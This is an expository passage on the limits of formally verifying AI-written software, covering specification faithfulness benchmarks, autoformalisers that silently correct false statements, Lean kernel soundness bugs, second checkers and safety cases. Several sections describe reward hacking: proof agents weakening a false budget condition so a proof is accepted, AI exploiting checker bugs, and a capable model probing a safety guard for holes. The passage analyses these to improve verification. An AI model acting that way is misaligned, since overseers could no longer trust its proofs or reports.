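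A specification's assumptions about the input can also be too strict, which reduces the number of inputs the proof covers. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an AI-written specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The specification assumes that the input is never a character such as "+", even though the function handles such characters correctly. It also guarantees only that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter, so a function that turned "a" into "Q" would pass.

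*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines a formal specification as faithful if it accepts exactly the input-output pairs that the people who described the task would accept. A specification that also accepts other pairs may let a wrong program pass verification, and one that rejects some of the intended pairs may cause a correct program to fail.

Nobody can check F = R directly, because R exists only as an informal description. Agarwal and colleagues instead tested specifications on examples. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, and had AI models write a specification of each for the Verus verifier. They turned the specifications into programs they could run on valid and invalid inputs, and on right and wrong answers. Many of the examples came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs.

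The best-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and right answers. Such tests can't detect a specification that accepts invalid inputs or wrong answers. Difficulty with the underlying task doesn't explain most of the failures. In a group of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, it solved 153 when told to write an ordinary Python program instead.

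An AI judge was a poor substitute for these tests. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications, it accepted 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study, so the pass rates are out of date.

Missing properties seem to be an even bigger problem when an AI agent has to decide what to prove. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* contains 884 tasks in which an agent turns a Python program into a Lean file with code, tests and theorems. Two of the agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, always produced files that compiled, but Lean compiles a theorem even if a placeholder stands in for its proof. Their theorems covered only about 10% of those in reference files that people had reviewed. This figure is rough because an AI judge estimated it, and a similar judge's scores correlated only moderately with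 human scores.

One task concerns a function that copies data from one array to another and refuses if the source is longer than the destination. The theorem that matters for security is that the copy succeeds only if the source fits. A theorem that merely restates what the function returns leaves this out.

Specifications omit some properties because the specification language can't express them. TLA+ is Lamport's language for describing state machines. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* that it can state that a group of computers eventually elects a leader in every run, but not that a new election remains possible from every state, because that compares alternative futures.

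### An impossible premise

Autoformalisers are AI models that translate ordinary language into formal statements. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested whether autoformalisers keep the errors in false statements. One of their examples was this step:

3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" is false, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 3ˣ, which is 45. But an autoformaliser called Kimina translated it into a theorem that Lean can prove. Kimina declared x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. An "if A, then B" statement is false only when A is true and B is false. Here A is never true, so the theorem holds whatever number replaces 51.

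When the step had the correct answer of 45, Kimina declared x a real number. With that declaration, the premise is true for x ≈ 1.46, and a prover could have refuted the version with the answer 51. Cornish and colleagues call this kind of mistranslation silent correction because it turns a false statement into a true one.

The researchers started with 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had judged free of errors, and had a language model alter each one to make it false. An autoformaliser translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, they counted a silent correction. This count is only a lower bound on the number of unfaithful translations, because the prover may fail to settle a statement, and a translation may have the right truth value but a different meaning.

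All four specially trained autoformalisers often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, also made them most often. Four general-purpose AI models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them much less often.

The same thing happens with mistakes that people make naturally. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the system had translated 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often it had repaired a student's small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose.

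### When a finished proof earns a reward

Cornish and colleagues think autoformalisers' silent correction of false statements is probably a side effect of training them to produce correct Lean proofs. A faithful translation of a false statement cannot be proved, so this training favours translations that correct the statement.

AI agents that write proofs are under similar pressure. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever the checker accepts its proof, and the task is to prove that the faulty payment agent stays within its budget. The condition spent ≤ 100 is false, so it can't be proved. The proof-writing agent could find and repair the fault in the guard, or it could replace the condition with "no reservation exceeds 100", which is already true because the guard requires spent + n ≤ 100. Both earn the reward, but the second takes one line. Training reinforces whatever gets a proof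 accepted, so the agent could learn to replace the condition without intending to deceive.

A checker's feedback can have a similar effect without any training. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the statements had translations that were accepted. (An earlier version of the study reported 89.5% and 60.5%.) Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and at least two of the three judged 54 of them unfaithful.

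The researchers also measured the effect of letting GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and try again:

| | Without error messages | With error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 54 | 203 |
| Compiled and accepted | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but rejected | 9 | 76 |

The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but almost half of the additional translations that compiled were rejected. Lean's messages helped the agent write valid statements without showing whether they still meant the same thing as the originals.

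More recent AI models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no access to Lean's messages, yet one of the original judges accepted 83% of their translations. An AI review of the 54 rejected translations found only four real errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted ones. The textbooks are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Translating a textbook theorem is also easier than deciding what a payment system should guarantee.

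The simplest protection is to stop the agent that writes the proof from changing the statement, as Google DeepMind did with the Signal proofs. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on theorems about real systems, in which the software that runs the agents guards against cheating. The best model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest theorems.

Writing the specification without looking at the code also helps. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that AI models wrote for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that matched the original requirements. When a specification wrongly let a faulty program pass, it was usually because the specification repeated the program's mistake rather than because it was too weak. Someone who sees only the requirements can't copy the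 code's mistakes, though they can still misunderstand the requirements.

### Testing a specification

A vacuity check looks for at least one case that satisfies a theorem's assumptions. For the theorem about 3ˣ = 5, it would find no natural number x that satisfies the equation. Such checks could prevent financial losses. Goldweber and colleagues report that in January 2022 the company Notional Finance found a flaw that allowed double spending in a verified smart contract, a program that handles payments on a blockchain. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed it.

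A liveness property can also expose a vacuous result. In an example from Mészáros and colleagues, three computers elect a leader, and a typing error in the system model prevents anything from happening. The safety property, that there are never two leaders, still passes, but the liveness property, that there is eventually a leader, fails. The PocketFlow specification that left document reading unmonitored needed a different check, because the agent was active but the monitored list stayed empty.

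These checks would not detect the faulty sorting specification, which has no impossible assumption. IronSpec includes a simple automatic check that would, because it warns the developer if the promised result doesn't depend on the input or if the specification leaves part of the output unrestricted. A warning of this kind led Goldweber and colleagues to a weakness in a verified encryption library from AWS. A function that returned a single zero byte for every message would have met the library's specification for encryption. The library's code appeared to be correct, but the proof would not have caught a later change that broke it.

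Developers can also test a specification on their own examples. For sorting, they might choose the input [42, 1, 500] and the wrong output [42, 500], then try to prove that the specification rejects this pair. With the faulty specification, the attempt fails, and the verifier can instead prove that the specification accepts the pair.

Mutation testing finds weaknesses in a specification that nobody thought to test for. IronSpec makes small changes to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, and discards those that don't make it stricter. It then repeats the proof with each remaining change. If the proof still passes, the program does more than the original specification required, and a person has to decide whether the specification should have required it. *MutDafny* changes the program instead. Suppose a developer has proved only that no reservation by the corrected payment agent exceeds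 100. Removing `pending` from the guard brings back the overspending fault, but the proof still passes, which shows that the specification doesn't rule out overspending.

With these methods, Goldweber and colleagues found ten faults in the specifications of six real verified systems. One of these systems was QBFT, a protocol that computers use to agree on the contents of a blockchain. Its description of an attacker gave the attacker too little power in one respect and too much in another, and the two mistakes hid each other. When the researchers corrected the first mistake, the safety proof failed.

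Changes that survive mutation testing don't always indicate faults. Goldweber and colleagues classed 13 of 61 surviving changes as false alarms. The method can also miss a fault that the program and its specification share, because a stricter specification would make the proof fail, so the change would not survive.

Testing a specification on examples is a form of behavioural inference about the specification. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding examples exposed more faulty specifications, although each addition helped less than the one before.

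### A description of the wrong program

SysMoBench tests how well AI models can write TLA+ descriptions of 11 real systems. In an account published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, the benchmark's developers say they had earlier asked Claude to describe the version of the Raft protocol in etcd, a widely used database. The result passed the syntax checks and ran without errors, but it was essentially the description in the appendix to the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code.

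To detect this, SysMoBench records the real program as it runs and cuts the recording into single steps, each made up of the state before, the action and the state after. A model checker then determines whether the TLA+ description allows each step. Leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on this conformance test. They averaged 41% on a separate test of whether their descriptions satisfied key safety and liveness properties.

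One specification of ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of computers, did not match the system's code. When a server changes its vote in an election, the code replaces the old vote with the new one. The specification kept both, so a later count could include a vote that the server had withdrawn. It also blocked any message from a later election round than the server's own, whereas the code updates the server's round and then processes the message.

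For a safety proof, leaving out real behaviour, as the cruise control model did with speeding, is usually a worse mistake than including impossible steps. Impossible steps may make a proof fail, but they can't hide a fault, because the proof still covers every step the program really takes.

Mechanical translation uses fixed rules to derive the system model from the code, so it doesn't depend on an AI model's interpretation of the program. OSS-Verify works this way. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, argue that this also makes mistakes easier to correct. Engineers can fix a faulty translation rule once for every program, whereas an AI model may make a different mistake each time. Engineers can also prove the translator correct.

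Differential fuzzing is a check that takes less work. It runs the system model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Any difference shows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only about the inputs and running conditions tested. For example, tests that make one purchase at a time would not reveal that the payment agent's code takes two steps where the system model takes one.

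Recordings have the same limitation. In one SysMoBench run, the recording of a lock contained no examples of one of the lock's operations, so the conformance test couldn't check that operation. Specula, an agent the same team built specially for this work, now gets full scores for both conformance and properties, so the 46% average isn't a limit on what AI can do.

*Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026) combines recorded test runs with proof. Antithesis, a software testing company, used Claude Fable 5.2 to write TLA+ descriptions of two Raft libraries, etcd's and HashiCorp's. It alternated between model checking, testing the real code and attempting proofs, and each exposed faults in the code or gaps in the descriptions. Antithesis repaired both until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the descriptions. The proofs establish the main safety properties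 of the two designs, for the features the descriptions include. The evidence that the running libraries follow those designs comes from the test runs.

### What reviewers can and can't judge

Tests and translators compare a specification with examples or code, but someone still has to judge whether it expresses what people want. Antithesis had people review its safety properties for this reason. Reviewers can also make mistakes, particularly when a specification defines a familiar symbol in an unusual way.

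One statement Zhang and colleagues used is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The AI agent's translation looks almost identical but is false, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation scores of 10, 5 and 2. Pairs of reviewers agreed on about 70% to 75% of the 69 rejected translations.

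AI judges can reduce the work of checking specifications, but they become less useful as specifications improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of those it rejects have real errors. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of those it rejects have real errors, and people checking the rejections will spend most of their time on false alarms.

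Short specifications are easier to review. A person can think hard about "spent ≤ 100" and whether it should include fees or refunds, but can't think as hard about every line they have to trust in the Signal proofs. Concrete examples help because people can often judge whether a particular payment should go through more easily than whether a formula is right.

### Sixteen fixes without a guarantee

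Faults in a specification or system model undermine a claim that a program is safe, but they matter less to someone looking for bugs. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads development of Claude Code at Anthropic, reported an experiment with the company's Claude Agent SDK, a set of tools for building AI agents. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that fixed bugs and race conditions, faults that depend on the order in which simultaneous operations happen. Tolmach and Klaus give the details.

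Formalising code can reveal bugs before anyone proves anything, because it forces decisions that ordinary code leaves implicit. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue shared by several processes. Its specification has to define which operations happen as a single step and whether the program can run out of memory. Similarly, anyone who writes down the payment agent's settling step has to state how much a merchant may collect, and may then notice that pending has no limit.

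An engineer can check each suspected bug against the real program, so a mistake in an AI-written system model usually wastes only the time spent on a false alarm. The 16 fixes are therefore good evidence that the method finds bugs, even if nobody reviewed the formal descriptions, but they don't show that the toolkit is now free of bugs. It is also hard to tell how much the formalisation contributed without comparing the method with an ordinary code review by the same AI model.

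In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) welcomes Cherny's result but rejects the idea that formal methods will solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all, since people can only verify properties they have stated. A formal description can be useful even without a complete proof, because engineers can run it alongside later versions of the code and investigate any differences.

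## How much confidence does a checked proof deserve?

Suppose a specification expresses exactly what people want, and a proof checker has accepted a proof that a program meets it. The program can still fail, because the proof relies on a trusted base that it doesn't cover. For a program written and proved in Lean, the trusted base usually includes:

- the kernel, which is Lean's built-in proof checker
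- the compiler, which turns the program into machine code
- the runtime, a library that handles memory and files for every Lean program
- the operating system and the hardware

The program may also contain parts about which nobody has proved anything.

### Fuzzing a verified program

lean-zip compresses and decompresses files in the widely used zlib format. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved that, for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing the result returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in 2026, with Claude doing the testing. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified.

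Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, a total of 105.8 million executions. It also wrote 48 test files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two other bugs.

The more serious one was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for its own records. The processor's 64-bit numbers go back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out wrong:

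(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the processor stores as 23

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them, which can overwrite other parts of memory. An attacker could trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file that gives a false size for its contents. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it could affect other Lean programs too.

The second bug, a denial-of-service fault, was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. This code uses the size stated in the file without checking it, so an attacker can use a tiny file with a stated size of billions of gigabytes to make the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved no theorems about this code.

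The absence of memory errors is impressive, since similar programs written in C have had them for decades, but the fuzzing is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for this particular proof. Lean prevents ordinary programs from reading outside an array whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about them, and Claude credited Lean's type system for the result. The theorem is about compressing and decompressing, not memory safety, and it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself. Both bugs involved malformed files from elsewhere.

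### Where earlier studies found the bugs

Researchers looking for bugs in other verified systems have also found them mostly outside the proved parts. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

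CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. The other compilers also had bugs in the middle end, which improves the program before translation, but CompCert's verified middle end had none. A blog post, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), quotes the researchers as saying they had spent about six CPU-years trying to break CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

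In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and others invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide.

The researchers found bugs in the specifications, the verification tools, and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects a verified protocol to the network and the disk, according to a passage from the study that Faria (2017) quoted in a mailing-list discussion. They found none in the protocols themselves in more than eight months of looking. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the verified code was based on wrong assumptions about parts such as the operating system,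 which it relied on to send messages.

These studies are good evidence that proof removes faults from the code it covers. That evidence is itself inferred from behaviour, since people searched for faults in that code and found none. Bugs outside the proved code, such as those in the shim layer, can still crash a user's server.

### When the kernel accepts a false proof

In the summer of 2026, people also found faults in Lean's kernel. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. A proof checker that accepts such a proof is called unsound. Anything follows from False, so someone who can prove it can also prove that the faulty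 payment agent never spends more than 100.

The fault was in how the kernel checked definitions of new data types. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, quotes the Lean developers' explanation. Some types take a parameter that does not appear in their contents. If one definition used such a type inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary type for its checks and left out the unused parameter. The kernel therefore never examined the expression supplied for that parameter, and a carefully chosen invalid expression led to a proof of False. The developers produced a fix within an hour of the report.

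Someone writing an ordinary proof would have been unlikely to trigger this bug by accident, because Lean's front end, which processes what people normally write, would have caught the invalid expression. An attacker needed a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. An AI agent rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof has more reason to find such a route. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, responded, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

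The developers had released a fix for another kernel bug six days before. Patrick Hulin found that bug with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026). Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had similar problems, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges.

Adding features to a kernel makes mistakes more likely. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The developers of Lean 4 extended that kernel, partly for speed, and the extensions introduced some soundness bugs. The Collatz proof relied on a bug in one of these extensions, which handles types nested inside other types. Lean's underlying logic is more trustworthy. Mario Carneiro proved that it is consistent, assuming that standard set theory with some additional axioms is consistent.

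In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described a different kind of flaw. Lean can calculate a result by applying definitions step by step or, faster, by compiling the calculation and running it as machine code. The two methods disagreed for a function that extracts part of a text. If the requested position was far beyond the end, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* derives the theorem from this contradiction, whereas Claude's genuine Lean proof has 13 million lines.

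The kernel wasn't at fault here. A proof that uses compiled code has to assume that the compiled code agrees with the definitions. Lean lists this assumption when a user asks what a theorem depends on, so a careful reader could spot the problem. Checking the assumptions would not have exposed the kernel bug, because Lean listed nothing suspicious for the proofs that exploited it.

### Checking the checkers

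Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that might be dishonest. It confirms that the proof is of the intended theorem, and it runs untrusted code in a sandbox so that the code can't interfere with the kernel. This protects against the bug Hulin found, but the developers say the Collatz bug could get past it. Comparator also has its own trusted base, which they say includes the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

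Comparator can also send a proof to a second checker. The best-known alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but an earlier version still accepted the Collatz proof, which exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The kernel failed to examine an expression, and the earlier nanoda examined the same expression but wrongly accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug the week before the kernel bug became known, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

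A second checker is still worth having, because a false proof then passes only if both checkers have a fault that lets it through. How much it adds depends on how different the two are. Lean4Lean's checker had the same fault as the kernel because its developers had carried over the official method for handling these types. Littlewood's warning about flight software, that separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently, applies here.

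The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website from Lean, tests checkers against each other. In late 2026 it had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, and tested each on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The official checker classified all 247 correctly, but the next soundness bug will probably involve a kind of proof missing from the test suite. Lean4Lean's approach goes further by proving a checker correct, although a person then has to trust whatever checks that proof.

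A repaired checker can re-examine old proofs quickly. The official checker takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest alternative takes about one minute. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their old proofs this way. Some certification schemes accept or require formal proofs as evidence, and Brossard points out that proofs from an affected version can't support a certificate until someone has rechecked them.

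### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists were arguing about how far to trust program proofs long before these bugs appeared. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, use the result and find nothing wrong. Proofs about programs were too long and tedious for anyone to do this, so the three saw little reason to believe them.

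The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He argued that a proof is about abstract objects, so it cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs a program.

Proof checkers have answered much of the first objection, because nobody needs to read a 600,000-line proof if a program has confirmed every step. People still need to examine the specification, the system model and the checker, but these are much shorter than the proofs. They can also go through the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. More than 9,000 public code repositories depend on Lean, according to the project itself, and the July bug came to light because someone investigated a surprising result.

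Fetzer was right that proof can't provide certainty about a machine. Calculations can't provide certainty about a bridge either, but engineers still use them. People can measure how often real systems depart from the mathematics, and the searches for bugs in CompCert and the distributed systems did so. Verifiers can also narrow the gap between proof and machine by proving theorems about compiled code, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

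Keles (2026) raises a modern version of these concerns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified". Anyone can check a bug report by running the program on the input that reportedly makes it fail. But to check a claimed proof about every input, a person has to examine the definitions, the system model and the prover, and a mistake in any of them can make the proof worthless.

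Keles points out that people used to have reasons besides the proof to trust verified software. Experts reviewed CompCert and seL4 and built other systems on them, and both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, far more than experts could review in the same way. Keles proposes replacing that phrase with a statement of which properties of which program have been proved, and everything the proof assumes.

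Bug reports do differ from proofs, but the difference is between finding a fault and claiming that there are none. Someone who calls a program safe because a million tests found no faults is also making a claim about untested inputs. A reviewer then has to judge whether the tests resembled real use and whether failures would have been noticed, which can be as hard as reviewing a system model. People can also report bugs in proofs. Gopinathan's short proof of False was one such report, and other people could run it as easily as a crashing input.

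Keles's list of what a proof assumes without verification would help reviewers, partly because many proofs share the same assumptions. All 239 OSS-Verify theorems rely on the same RISC-V model, so one careful review of the model would serve all of them, and one mistake in it could undermine them all.

### Perfect programs and reliable programs

If a checked proof isn't certain, its value has to be judged in terms of probability. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) explain in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* how to compare such a proof with evidence from testing. They distinguish the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it handles every possible demand correctly, from the rate at which it would fail if it were imperfect. Handling a demand correctly means doing what people actually require, so a program that meets a faulty specification isn't perfect.

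Let P be the probability of perfection and θ the probability that a faulty version of the program fails on each use. The chance of surviving T uses without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)ᵀ

The second term shrinks as T grows, but the first doesn't, because a perfect program never fails. If P is 0.99, the program has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of uses. By contrast, a program known to fail once in 10,000 uses has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 100,000 uses, since (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

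Bertolino and Strigini calculate the chance of no failures over the whole life of three kinds of system. The columns on the right give this chance for different failure rates per use:

| System | Uses in its lifetime | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system in a nuclear plant | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system in one type of airliner | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
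| Critical system in one model of car | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

Testers can demonstrate a failure rate low enough for the nuclear plant. For the car, even a rate of one failure in a billion uses would almost certainly lead to failures somewhere, and nobody could test enough to establish that rate in advance. In all three cases, a 99% probability of perfection would give at least a 99% chance of no failures.

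The remaining 1% differs from a 1% failure rate because every copy of a program has the same design. If a program installed in a million cars has a design fault, all of them have it. The probability of perfection also doesn't measure how bad a fault would be. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. A single realistic test can expose a fault like that, so they recommend testing even a program thought to be perfect.

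### A simple backup that might be perfect

A high probability of perfection is more plausible for a simple program than for a complicated one, and engineers can take advantage of this by using both. Many protection systems have two separate channels that monitor for danger, and either can shut the plant down, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider the case where channel A is an ordinary program that presumably has faults, and channel B is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect.

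If both channels were known to have faults, engineers couldn't multiply their failure rates, because both might fail on the same difficult demands. But channel B can fail only if it isn't perfect, and whether it is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arises. This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B isn't perfect)

If A fails on at most one demand in 10,000 and B has a 99% chance of being perfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. By the 3/n rule, testers could establish A's failure rate with 30,000 failure-free demands, whereas establishing the whole system's rate the same way would take 3 million.

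The formula assumes that both numbers are known. In practice they are uncertain, and the same mistake could affect both. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the designers of A and B misread the same requirement. If they did, A fails once in 100 demands and B is imperfect; otherwise, A fails once in 100,000 demands and B is perfect. On average, A fails about 1.1 times in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, so multiplying the averages gives a limit of about one failure in 900,000 demands. The correct limit is 1% of 1 in 100, or one in 10,000. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, derive limits that hold however an assessor's doubts about the two channels are linked, though these limits are more conservative.

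One could treat an AI agent the same way, with the model's good behaviour as channel A and a proved guard as channel B. A harmful action gets through only if the model attempts it and the guard fails to stop it. But a capable model might probe the guard for holes and attempt more harmful actions if there were any. Its failure rate would then depend on whether the guard was perfect, so multiplying the two numbers would give a limit that is too low.

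### Where could 0.99 come from?

A proof checker's approval doesn't come with a probability. Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible to claim a probability of at least 90% in two situations. The first is a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, written in a few lines that people have checked with great care. The second is a formally proved claim about only one kind of failure, such as deadlock, where parts of a program wait for each other forever. The payment agent's budget guard fits both descriptions, but a language model fits neither.

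The record of similar programs would be a more objective source. If a team has verified many programs with the same method, and none has turned out to be faulty, the 3/n rule applies to programs as it does to tests. The team would need about 300 programs without a fault to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such programs are faulty.

Existing records are much shorter than this. Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the protocols of three verified systems, but even if all three were perfect, three successes are consistent with a fault rate of up to 63%. A clean record for all 239 OSS-Verify theorems would lower that limit to about 1.3% if the theorems were independent, but they aren't, because they rely on the same system model and came from the same pipeline. Someone would also have to keep looking for faults in the verified programs for years, since a fault that nobody has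 looked for doesn't show up in the record. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that the necessary statistics were not available, even where perfection was plausible.

The program's own record can help as well. If a program has completed n uses without failing, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of perfection:

P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)ⁿ)

Suppose P, the probability that the program is perfect, is 90% before it enters service, and a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 uses without failure, P rises to 99.5%. But if a faulty version would fail once in a million uses, the same 3,000 uses raise P to only 90.03%, because the fault would probably not have appeared yet. The increase depends heavily on θ, the failure rate of a faulty version, which is unknown.

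This matters less for predictions about the near future, because a fault too rare to have appeared in the past n uses is also fairly unlikely to appear in the next n. Write x for (1 − θ)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty program survives n uses. After n clean uses, the chance of a failure in the next n is

(1 − P) x (1 − x) / (P + (1 − P) x)

With P at 0.9, the program has at least a 97% chance of repeating its clean record, whatever the value of θ. With P at 0.5, the minimum is still about 83%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who started with no reason to expect a low failure rate, could claim only 50%. Even moderate confidence in a proof therefore makes a clean record much more informative, although the prediction covers only a period as long as the record itself.

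*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* notes that such estimates can be used to judge whether a single system will run for its whole life without failing, and to assess systems with two channels. In both cases, an unjustified estimate of 0.99 would be worse than admitting ignorance, because a precise-looking number would hide the most important assumption. Bertolino and Strigini conclude that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to obtain, except perhaps for extremely simple programs.

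### Safety cases for AI systems

Regulators and developers often combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the agent never exceeds its budget". Evidence is something a reviewer can examine, such as a test result or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones.

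In aviation, rail and nuclear power, safety cases are mostly deductive. Engineers design the system to a precise specification, identify what could go wrong, and show that the design prevents it. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why this approach isn't enough for AI systems. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so evaluators may have to argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. A company that runs an AI application may also rely on a model that another company can change without notice.

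Lee and colleagues therefore recommend combining deduction with statistical and other empirical reasoning, and they include formal methods as one of seven families of evidence. For the payment agent, a safety case might divide up the work like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The guard keeps spent + pending at or below 100 | checked proof | a change to the guard, or a bug in the proof checker |
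| The running program behaves as the system model describes | tests that compare the two | a new version of the program, compiler or runtime |
| Merchants never collect more than the agent reserved | contract with the payment provider, and past statements | a new provider or new charging rules |
| The budget rule covers the costs the user cares about | review of the rule using example payments | a new kind of fee or refund |
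| The AI model rarely buys things the user doesn't want | a sample of sessions | a new AI model or new kinds of task |

If the first four claims are true, the agent must stay within the user's budget. The uncertainty in that conclusion comes from the evidence for each claim. If each of the four has at most a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has at least a 96% chance of being true. A perfect proof of the first claim would raise that minimum only to 97%. To raise it further, the developer would need better tests, a firmer contract or a more careful review.

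The fifth claim is about a rate, and the budget proof doesn't support it at all. An agent can stay within its budget of 100 and still spend all of it on things nobody asked for.
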